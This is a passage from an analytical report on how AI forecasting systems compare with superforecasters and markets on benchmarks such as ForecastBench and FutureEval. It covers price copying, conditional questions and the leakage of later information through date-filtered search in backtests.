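The spring season had too few questions to detect small gaps in average score reliably. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 1.8 points for the average score and a standard deviation of about 18 points for scores on single questions. With 99 questions, a conventional significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 5 points and will usually miss anything much smaller. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points as reliably would take about 1,700 questions, or seventeen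 seasons.

The summer p-value implies a larger standard error, about 3.2 points, so the summer data are consistent with the bots being either clearly worse or clearly better than the professionals.

Showing that two teams are equal requires an equivalence test, in which a researcher decides in advance how large a gap would matter and then checks that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail, although the summer gap was smaller. Wilson concludes only that the sample cannot confirm that the professionals were ahead. The sample also gives no evidence of further progress, since the change from spring to summer has a p-value of 0.784.

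### ForecastBench: a comparison across two years

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data series. One asked whether ACLED, a database of political violence, would record more riots in the Philippines in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than the country's 30-day average over the previous year. The other half are market questions from four forecasting platforms. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June and September 2025. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

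Because Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it estimates difficulty from the Brier score of the market price. For dataset questions, it uses a model of the form

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + error,

where aᵢ is the forecaster's general level of error and dⱼ is the difficulty of the question. Forecasters who answered some of the same questions link those who did not.

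Suppose that the superforecasters beat model A by 0.030 on questions from 2024, that model B beat model A by 0.020 on questions from 2025, and that model C beat model B by 0.015 on questions from 2026. Combining these results puts model C ahead of the superforecasters by 0.005, though the two never answered the same question. Each comparison also adds uncertainty. If the three had independent standard errors of 0.006, the standard error of the combined estimate would be about 0.010, twice the lead.

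The chain also depends on the linking models continuing to forecast equally well. A model that cannot read the news may get worse as its training text ages. If the adjustment did not allow for this, it would overstate the difficulty of later questions and give newer models too much credit. For market questions, the adjustment is also fair only if market prices were as accurate in 2026 as in 2024.

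In October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and projected that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, although the superforecasters still ranked first overall. One-sided tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Each p-value is the probability that an equally accurate system would have finished at least that far behind by chance. The case for parity is therefore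 stronger for Cassi's system than for the other three, which may well be less accurate than the superforecasters even though the differences were not statistically significant.

On dataset questions, which make up one half of the benchmark, AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and by July 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. On market questions, the other half, Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute considers this more significant, because market questions often need judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates. But systems on the main leaderboard may use market prices, so a lead on market questions does not show how a system would do without them.

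The institute cautioned in the announcement that the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. It also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which it considers more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

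### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells its superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, disputes the parity claim. It has a commercial interest in the reputation of human forecasters, though it is also building AI forecasting tools. Its objections are detailed enough to consider on their merits.

The main objection is that the human forecasts are old. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes ForecastBench as a contest between AI systems that keep improving and a 2024 snapshot of human forecasters. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch, who heads Good Judgment, proposes a new contest in which both sides have the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules. The institute accepts that the comparison is getting weaker, which is one reason for the new round.

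FutureEval already meets most of Hatch's conditions. In July, Good Judgment could still point out that Metaculus's professionals had led by a large margin in every quarterly contest, but Wilson's September analysis of the spring contest put their lead at 1.25 points. Hatch had anticipated this objection by arguing that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment Superforecasters (the company owns the trademark), who are selected separately and work in teams. The distinction is fair, but Hatch gives no evidence that Good Judgment's forecasters would do better on the same questions.

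Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also objects that the superforecasters answered many questions under severe time pressure, without teams. About eight people forecast each question, while the company's basic service uses at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. The article cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. This suggests that the 2024 scores understate what superforecasters can do. However, Metaculus's professionals could discuss every question, and the best bots still nearly matched them. The lack of updates matters more for a probability series, but neither FutureEval nor ForecastBench tests how well people or machines revise a forecast over several months.

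The choice of questions is a third problem. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment regards these as effectively dataset questions, because a sports database or a temperature record can settle them. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. The company also points out that developers now know the sources and templates of the dataset questions and can tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time. This last complaint is hard to answer, because a system that does well on ForecastBench's riot questions may have learned patterns specific to those questions.

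Some superforecasters also suspect that systems ranked above them got there by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who thought that, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If ten systems were exactly as good as the superforecasters and their luck were independent, at least one would rank above them 99.9% of the time. Topping a leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that a system is better than the superforecasters. Luck is a weaker objection to claims of parity, since clearly inferior systems would seldom score so close to the superforecasters. But early rankings can mislead, and three of the four Google DeepMind models that were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026 had fallen below them by mid-April. The institute says its analysis shows the early results are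 fairly stable.

Good Judgment's evidence that superforecasters are still better comes mostly from interest rate decisions. It cites a Financial Times backtest that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve meetings from November 2024. The system did about as well as the market. Before the cut in September 2025, the superforecasters were at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the system was below 90% for a time. But a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.0064, so one meeting adds very little evidence that superforecasters are better. Markets on the federal funds rate are also extremely liquid, so these results may not apply to thin markets.

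### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. Metaculus runs it over several months, with new topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes. On 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer cup with 661 points, ahead of two people on 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September. The news agency AFP reported in October, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that no AI had won before.

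*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) includes the August leaderboard. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. Even so, de Neufville compares the cup to an exhibition match. Bots do not get tired or busy, so they can answer every question and revise their answers often, while many of the people forecast in their spare time. Participants on the main Metaculus site can also see the crowd's forecast once the site reveals it, so a bot may be able to learn from its human competitors. First place in the cup is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a near-draw with ten professionals whose forecasts the bots could not see. But the cup may be closer to monitoring in one respect, because it favors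 forecasters who keep up with a question.

### From tournament questions to monitoring questions

Superforecasters cost too much for most monitoring questions, so the realistic alternative to a language model is usually a stale price, a historical rate or the opinion of whichever analyst covers the country. The median forecast from members of the public ranked second on ForecastBench's leaderboard when the benchmark began and 22nd by October 2025, with several language models ahead of it. The tournaments therefore give good reason to think that the best systems beat an untrained person on similar questions, but it is harder to judge how closely monitoring questions resemble those in the tournaments.

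Tournament questions usually resolve soon after they are asked. All the questions in FutureEval's spring season resolved by May, so none covered the rest of the year. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that the questions resolved so far were mostly those with the nearest deadlines. A question about whether a coup will happen this year is within the usual range of a tournament in November, but not in January. The evidence that AI has caught up with human forecasters therefore mainly covers the last few months before an outcome.

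Tournament questions are more clearly worded than most monitoring questions, yet Metaculus still had to annul 30 of the 327 questions in the spring season. An analyst who writes questions alone, about events that are hard to define, should expect to annul a larger share. Language models may not help much with the writing, since in Good Judgment's trials they wrote questions with ambiguous rules and relied on data that did not exist. Questions modelled on ForecastBench's dataset questions may avoid these problems. For example, an analyst can ask whether ACLED will record more riots in a country next month than its monthly average there over the past year, instead of asking whether the country will become unstable. The database settles the question, and the forecasting systems have had some of their best results on questions of this type. However, a count of riots is only a proxy for the danger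 that the analyst cares about.

It is less clear whether people or machines forecast obscure questions better. Hatch expects people to keep their advantage where data are scarce and the situation is changing, but admits that nobody has tested this. De Neufville argues that machines can make up for weaker judgement by doing far more research. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Few human forecasters would do that for a single question. This advantage depends on the facts being on the public web in a form the system can read, and de Neufville notes that it still can't read some web pages.

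FutureEval's score, like the Brier score, barely registers large relative errors on rare events. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in FutureEval's spring season resolved Yes. Suppose instead that every question had a true probability of 2%, and that the professionals always answered 2% and the bots 6%. The bots' expected score would be

100 × [0.02 × ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.98 × ln(0.94/0.98)] ≈ −1.9.

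A season of 99 questions would probably fail to detect that gap, although the bots' probabilities would be three times too high.

A project by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, comes closer to real monitoring. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' reasoning. The experts forecast only six of the events, so most of the questions have no expert forecast to compare with the AI systems' forecasts. Once the questions resolve, the project could show whether the systems forecast slow political risks as well as they forecast Tesla's deliveries.

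## Accuracy when there is no market price to copy

Many tournament questions also have a price on a prediction market. A language model forecaster that finds the price and moves it by a point or two will score well, even if it understands little about the events. When an analyst asks it about a coup that no exchange lists, it has no price to start from. Its score on listed questions is then a poor guide to its accuracy on unlisted ones, and the more of that score came from the price, the worse a guide it is.

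ForecastBench lets researchers measure how closely models copy market prices, because its market questions include the source platforms' probabilities from ten days before forecasts are due. Some of these platforms, such as Metaculus, collect forecasts instead of trades, but the benchmark treats their probabilities as prices too. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues looked into why GPT-4.5 still led the language models on market questions after newer models had joined, and found that it mostly copied the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The median difference was half a percentage point.

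Copying market prices also hid how fast models were improving. On the leaderboard for models that get neither prices nor tools, the best Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 on the main leaderboard, where models had access to prices.

### How ForecastBench entrants compare with the price

The fullest analysis, in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), covers 423,396 forecasts of market questions that had resolved by 11 August 2026. It includes 527 entrants, each with at least fifty resolved market questions. Dominus calculated the difference between each entrant's Brier score and the market price's score on the same questions, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to see whether luck could explain the difference. The price was significantly more accurate than 442 of the 527 entrants. After a correction for the number of tests, no entrant was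 significantly more accurate than the price.

The correction matters because 527 tests will produce some winners by luck. Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold for significance so that no more than about 5% of the reported findings should be false. Without the correction, two entrants beat the price, Cassi AI's system by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters' median by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). Dominus estimates that about ninety entrants could be roughly as good as the price. If all of them were exactly as good, luck alone would make about two look better.

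Dominus nevertheless thinks it fair to take these two results at face value, because other people had singled out both entrants before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who are the obvious human benchmark and whose forecasts date from 2024. It is weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute drew attention to Cassi's system in July because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus then tested it on largely the same questions, where that lead would usually persist.

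Dominus also overstates how many entrants did worse than the price in their prompts. The count of 442 uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the day it was due, ten days after the price the entrant was shown. On the 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entrant who submitted every price exactly as shown would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the newer price on average, and with enough questions would be counted among the 442. On the public leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries scored no better than someone who copied the newer price would have. Copying the older price would still have done at least as well as 204 of them, about three quarters.

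### The score of a pure copier

It is possible to work out exactly what a copier would score. On ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the formula for market questions is

index = 100 × (1 − √(D + C)),

where D is the forecaster's Brier score minus the score of the due-date price on the same questions, and C is the average Brier score of the due-date price over the whole pool of questions. On 11 August, C was 0.076935. For a forecaster who somehow submitted the due-date price every time, D is zero, and the index is 100 × (1 − √0.076935) = 72.26. For a forecaster who submitted the price shown in the prompt, D is the 0.007594 penalty for using older prices, so

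100 × (1 − √(0.007594 + 0.076935)) = 70.93.

Any entrant that scores below 70.93 would have done better, on a representative set of questions, by submitting the market price it was given. The table compares this score with several others from Dominus's analysis and gives the equivalent Brier score for each in the last column.

| Forecaster | Index, market questions | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
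| Always 50% | 50 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copy of the price shown | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The rows for ForecastBench's own models come from running each model twice on identical questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus matched 2,916 pairs of forecasts from 30 such runs. The price improved the score in 29 of the 30, and the median gain was 15.7 points. Without the price, the models were barely better than a coin toss. With it, they still scored almost three points worse than the price itself, so on average their changes to the price made it less accurate.

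These models are a weak baseline because they had no search or other tools, so they knew nothing about events after their training. A system that reads the news should lose much less accuracy when there is no market price.

It is also hard to tell from the forecasts alone which of the stronger entrants copy market prices. Among the top thirty, the anonymous entries red-lizard and blue-turtle had 67% and 58% of their forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price. Copying could explain these matches, but so could independent judgement, because half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If the price of an unlikely event is 1%, a good forecaster who has never seen the price may well say 1% too. Outside entrants do not publish their prompts, so nobody can tell whether a match comes from the supplied price, a live price that the system looked up, or independent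 judgement. Good Judgment would be surprised if other entrants had not found the shortcut of fetching live prices on the day they submit.

The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their forecasts were more accurate than the prices, which shows that they improved on them. ForecastBench does not measure how well people, or the best systems, forecast the same events without seeing the prices.

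A copier's score also changes over time. C rose by 36.9% between April and August 2026 because the newer questions were harder for the market. This lowered the superforecasters' published score on market questions from 80.3 to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Anyone who quotes an index score should therefore also give the copier's score for the same date.

### Forecasts made without the price

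Some experiments have withheld the price, and their results depend heavily on what else the model could read.

At one extreme, the model sees only the wording of the question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models this way on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the share of those questions that resolved Yes would have scored 0.216, so the models had skill scores of about 0.11 to 0.15 against it. This small advantage may be overstated, because three of the four models had training cutoffs later than June 2025 and could have learned some of the outcomes. The results for particular subjects are erratic. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, which mostly shows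 that 34 questions are too few to draw conclusions from.

Good evidence improves accuracy, though in at least one case the market price helped more. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi contracts about whether a company would use a particular word on its next quarterly earnings call with investors. All the forecasts were made as of seven days before the call.

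| What GPT-5.1 received | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.264 |
| Company news and the transcript of the previous call | 0.199 |
| The same, with the market price added | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| No model, market price alone | 0.140 |

The model given all the evidence and the price did worse than the price alone, as ForecastBench's models had. Kim and colleagues then averaged the price with the model's revision, giving the price 70% of the weight, and reached 0.139, a gain of only 0.001, for which they give no interval. The model was most useful when the price was uncertain. In the 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70% and the model's probability was below 50%, the model was closer to the outcome 22 times.

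Whether a word will come up on an earnings call is an odd thing to forecast, and the model could not choose its own searches. The system that Alur and colleagues built at Bridgewater is closer to what an analyst might use. They tested it on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, varying whether it could search and whether it saw the market price. When they withheld the price, they also blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets.

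| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. With search but no price, the system scored better than that, which neither GPT-5.1 nor ForecastBench's own models did. Adding the price improved the searching system's score by about 12%, whereas it had cut the equivalent Brier score of ForecastBench's own models by more than half. The news and the price contain much of the same information, so a system that finds the news gains less from the price.

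The 0.085 calls for caution because it comes from a backtest on only 76 questions. The system also used the price supplied with the questions, which in ForecastBench is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, so it may have read news published after that price was recorded. The score of 0.116 without search or price is suspiciously good for a model with no recent information. One likely reason is that the questions date from July 2024, only weeks after the training cutoff of models such as OpenAI's o3. ForecastBench's paired runs continue into 2026, when many models' knowledge is much more out of date.

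Alur and colleagues looked for the weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price that best predicted outcomes on the 1,610 questions from liquid markets, where the system alone had trailed the price. The best mixture gave 67% of the weight to the price and 33% to the system (95% interval 12% to 47%). On questions left out of the fitting, it scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone, an improvement of about 4% on a price that was already good. A forecast that merely repeated the price could not have improved on it, so the system's forecasts must have contained information that traders had missed or been slow to use.

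They repeated the exercise on the 76 ForecastBench questions, and the system received 87% of the weight. This is less impressive than it looks because the system's forecasts probably already reflected the market price. Its score was 0.075, the same as that of the version with the price in its prompt.

The live test in August 2025 is the clearest evidence that the system was not copying. Alur and colleagues withheld the price, blocked the market websites and compared its forecasts with the prices of 1,750 markets that were still open. The mean squared difference was 0.052, a typical gap of about 23 percentage points, though a few very large gaps could account for much of that average. By comparison, GPT-4.5's median gap on ForecastBench was half a percentage point. Liquid prices are usually accurate, so much of the difference in the live test was probably the system's own error. An analyst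 who wants an early warning where no price exists would have to accept errors of that kind, without a market price to check them against.

### A system that looks up the price itself

A system with web access can find the market price even if the prompt leaves it out. This happened in the Financial Times's July 2026 backtest on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanation for the April 2026 meeting included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, the system listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities of a rate change, as anchors for its outside view.

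The system thus took its outside view from traders rather than from past frequencies. Good Judgment quotes the Financial Times as concluding that the system lacked "the judgment to see where the market errs".

That verdict may be right, but the test cannot establish it. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the backtest covers only about fourteen decisions, many of which were hardly in doubt. Relying on the price is also sensible when the market is as liquid as the one for federal funds futures, and the system is useful to an analyst who wants the best available probability of a rate cut.

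Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* quotes an earlier analysis by the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss, who found that superforecasters had beaten the futures market on Federal Reserve decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were still doing so in 2025. Even if the AI system had matched the superforecasters, its result would tell us little about how well it could forecast a coup, because nobody knows what it would have forecast without FedWatch. Running it again on the same meetings with all market trackers blocked would be inexpensive and would show how much of its accuracy came from market prices.

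### Questions with a condition attached

Policy staff often want to know what will happen if a government acts, such as whether sanctions will make a coup more likely or whether a ceasefire will hold if peacekeepers arrive. Prediction markets rarely list such questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives two reasons: an exchange has to refund everybody if the condition never comes true, and these contracts attract fewer customers than sports betting. A language model can answer a conditional question as easily as any other, and the forecasting companies FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts to their customers.

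A conditional probability is the chance of one event among the cases where another event happens. For a coup C and sanctions S,

P(C | S) = P(C and S) / P(S).

This is not the effect of sanctions on coups. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country falls into a political crisis this year. In a crisis, the chance of sanctions is 80% and the chance of a coup is 15%. Without a crisis, the chance of sanctions is 10% and the chance of a coup is 1%. Suppose also that the sanctions themselves have no effect at all. We then have

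P(C | S) = (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 10.3%,

while the chance of a coup without sanctions comes to about 1.7%. Both probabilities are correct. A minister who read them as cause and effect would conclude that sanctions make a coup six times as likely, when in fact the crisis causes both.

Alexander spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, who suggested adding the common causes to the condition. In the example, we would ask for the chance of a coup with a crisis and sanctions, with a crisis and no sanctions, and so on. The answers are 15% in a crisis and 1% otherwise, with or without sanctions, which correctly shows that sanctions have no effect. Ten yes-or-no background factors would give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people but feasible for a language model. At least one company does something similar, but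 Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method may still give the wrong answer if an analyst leaves out an important factor such as the crisis, even if many others are included.

The evidence on accuracy is thin. The institute tested language models on conditional ("what if") questions around late 2025 and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently partly because they did not fully understand conditions. Alexander gives no scores. In November 2026 the researchers thought models were still worse than the best superforecasters at these questions, and would not guess how they compared with an average intelligent person. They expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new benchmark that should give results within a few months. Until then, the good tournament results of 2026 should not be assumed to extend to conditional questions.

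Researchers can check one thing without waiting for any outcome. The probabilities must satisfy

P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S).

If a system gives 10% for a coup with sanctions, 2% without them and 24% for the sanctions, those numbers imply an overall coup probability of about 3.9%. If it gives 8% when asked directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. A forecast can pass this check and still be inaccurate, but a series that fails it has no clear meaning.

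Scoring is slower because a forecast of what happens after sanctions can be scored only if there are sanctions. If that happens 24% of the time, a thousand questions yield about 240 scores. Causal forecasts are even harder to score, since nobody sees the same country in the same year both with and without sanctions. The institute's solution is to use Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, play on many times and count the results. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but hopes that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts will be similar in both. That is a large assumption, because a country in crisis lacks the fixed rules that a model can learn in a game.

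### A fair test

Prophet Arena, the benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), gives every model the latest prices and trading volumes along with the same set of news sources, then scores the models against the market. This design is reasonable for testing whether a model can correct a price, but testing how a model would do without a price requires a different design.

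A test of accuracy without a market price has to keep the price out of the search results as well as the prompt. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets, but newspapers now quote Polymarket odds in political reporting, and the Federal Reserve example shows that a futures tracker is just as good a source. A careful tester would also block trackers and bookmakers, screen the remaining pages for quoted odds, and record everything the system read so that others can check for leaked prices. Articles by country experts should stay, since an analyst following an event with no market could read them too. Running every question twice, with and without the price, would show how much the system depends on it, as ForecastBench's paired runs do for bare models.

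Listed events get more news coverage, so even with a perfect screen, a listed question with its price hidden differs from a question that never had a price. Some of the test questions should therefore come from subjects that no exchange covers. ForecastBench's dataset questions partly meet this need, but they come with the current value of the series in the prompt and a long history to calculate from. No such history exists for a question such as whether a particular general will stay loyal.

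All the forecasters must also answer on the same day, since a later forecast can look better simply because there was more news to read. In Bright Line Watch's July 2026 collection, Mantic's forecasts date from 16 June, FutureSearch's from 7 to 27 July, and the Metaculus probabilities from 11 August.

For questions without a market, the minimum test is to compare the model's forecast with the historical rate. A better test would also compare it with the probability that the responsible analyst writes down before seeing the model's forecast.

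For rare events, such a test needs to be much larger than most people would expect. In the earlier example, 20% of countries are in crisis with a 15% risk of a coup, and the rest have a 1% risk. A forecaster who always gives the overall rate of 3.8% has an expected Brier score of 0.0366. One who knows the exact risk in every country has an expected score of 0.0334, the best possible. A conventional significance test would need about 1,060 independent country-years, or 21 years of forecasts for fifty countries, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A real system would know less than the perfect forecaster, so the test would take longer.

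An analyst could test a system's accuracy within a year or two on questions about more frequent events, such as whether a defence minister will lose office or whether riots will double. The analyst would then have to assume that the system forecasts coups about as well.

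## How later information enters through search results

A live test on frequent events still takes a year or two and produces no values for the past. A researcher who wants to compare the threat of sanctions against several countries with their trade since 2021 has to back-fill the series. This means asking today's system to forecast as of 4 October 2021, then as of 11 October, and so on to the present. For each date, the system should read only what a person could have read on that day.

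Turning off web search would keep later news out of the forecasts, but it would also make them much worse, since much of these systems' skill comes from search. Researchers usually use a search engine's date filter instead, which is meant to return only pages dated before the as-of date. They call later information that gets past the filter retrieval leakage.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, put the problem in symbols. Let W(t) be the web on date t, and S(Q, W) the results that a search service returns for queries Q. The forecaster should see S(Q, W(t)). A researcher who searches on a later date T and applies a date filter gets

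{d in S(Q, W(T)) : date(d) ≤ t},

the pages among today's results whose stated date is no later than t. These pages appear in their present wording, the present search service chose them, and their stated dates may be wrong. A strict filter also removes good evidence, because a page with no date fails the test even if it was online at the time. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a publication date.

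### Five ways past a date filter

Many pages change while keeping an old date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a November 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. A search limited to pages dated before the question returned a missile-tracking database first published in 2017, which had since been updated to list launches up to 2023. Published statistics also change. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which restated its 1998 to 2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer give the original figures.

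The page around an old article can also contain newer material. The same missile search returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a "related articles" section beside it described a launch in December 2023.

Sometimes a page's stated date is wrong. For a question about whether another state would join NATO before 2024, El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that also reported that Finland had joined in 2023. Checking the page's own date as well as the search engine's would not have caught the error.

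A page can reveal that an event did not happen by leaving it out. One question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filtered search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that included no war, so a model could infer that the answer was no.

The last route is the hardest to close because every page involved may be old and unaltered. A search engine ranks old pages using current methods and knowledge of what turned out to matter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and found an article on how the Electoral College works. They describe such cases as strongly suggestive, since nobody can now see how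 the engine would have ranked those pages at the time. In a series of coup probabilities, a search about a country's army might similarly rank a profile of an obscure colonel first because the colonel later seized power.

### How often filtered searches leak

El Lahib and colleagues measured the problem on settled questions from Metaculus tournaments, using Google for 393 questions and DuckDuckGo for 389 of them. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 queries, and the researchers fetched about a hundred pages, using the search engine's filter to exclude pages dated after the question opened. Another language model then graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the answer itself).

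About a third of the pages contained later information. At least one page revealed the answer directly for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Including pages with a strong clue raises these figures to 71% and 81%. Two people checked the model's grades on 134 pages and agreed exactly on 76% of them, with most disagreements between neighbouring grades.

These percentages depend on fetching a hundred pages per question, and many forecasters read far fewer. The 2025 questions with at least one page that revealed the answer had an average of 2.6 such pages. A forecaster that read fifteen of the hundred pages at random would see about 0.4 of them on average. But forecasters don't choose pages at random, and a relevance ranking would probably put a page reporting the outcome near the top.

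El Lahib and colleagues tested how much leaked answers improve forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions opened in 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. They gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, different sets of pages. With no pages, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.244, barely better than answering 50% every time. The score was 0.242 with an average of 73.5 clean pages and 0.108 with an average of about five strongly leaking pages, so nearly all the benefit of search in this test came from the leaks. However, the model never saw the mixture of clean and leaking pages that a real backtest would return, so the experiment does not measure how much a typical backtest gains. The same model also graded the pages for leaks, so it may have misread some pages the same way when grading and when forecasting.

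### What leakage does to a long series

Pages retrieved for older questions contain later information more often because they have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of the pages retrieved for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained it, compared with 35% for 2023 and 27% for 2025. The figures for DuckDuckGo are similar.

A rough calculation shows how this would bend the sanctions series. Suppose that an honest forecaster would have given a 20% chance of sanctions for every country in every year. Leaking pages point to 95% if sanctions followed and 5% if they did not. If the system gives those pages a weight w equal to their share of the results, its forecast is

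(1 − w) × 20% + w × (95% or 5%).

| As-of year | Share of leaking pages | Forecast if sanctions followed | Forecast if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46% | 55% | 13% |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 16% |

A real system would not weigh pages so mechanically, but its error would go in the same direction. The series would appear to have predicted sanctions, and more clearly in 2021 than in 2025. Traders in 2021 faced a 20% risk in both kinds of country and presumably reacted similarly. The researcher would see a gap of about 40 percentage points in the estimated risk but no difference in trade, and might wrongly conclude that threats of sanctions hardly affect trade.

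### Search results stored before the outcome

The cleanest solution is to save the search results while the question is still open. Tao and colleagues did this for 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, starting on 14 September 2026. Every two days for two weeks, they sent queries to four commercial search services and stored all 131,542 results. Each result is therefore known to have been available on the day it was stored, whatever date the page gives.

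They then tested whether a later search could have replaced the stored results. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the last searches for 60 of the questions, with and without each service's date filter. A language model that knew the outcomes counted the questions whose results virtually stated the answer. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made forecasts from the filtered results.

| Search service | Answer all but stated, no filter | Answer all but stated, date filter | Brier score with filtered results |
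|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper (Google results) | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | no suitable filter | not tested |

With search results that Tavily had returned before the outcomes, the model scored 0.224. The judge found that these results nearly stated the answer for 10% of the questions, but in most of those cases the fact was already public or the judge was wrong. Exa's filter did so badly because it let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results.

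Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports and culture, where one page with a final score is enough to reveal the answer. For questions about sanctions, search results might reveal the answer less completely. But the share of individual results that leaked through the filters, 17% to 27%, is close to the 27% that El Lahib and colleagues found on Google for 2025.

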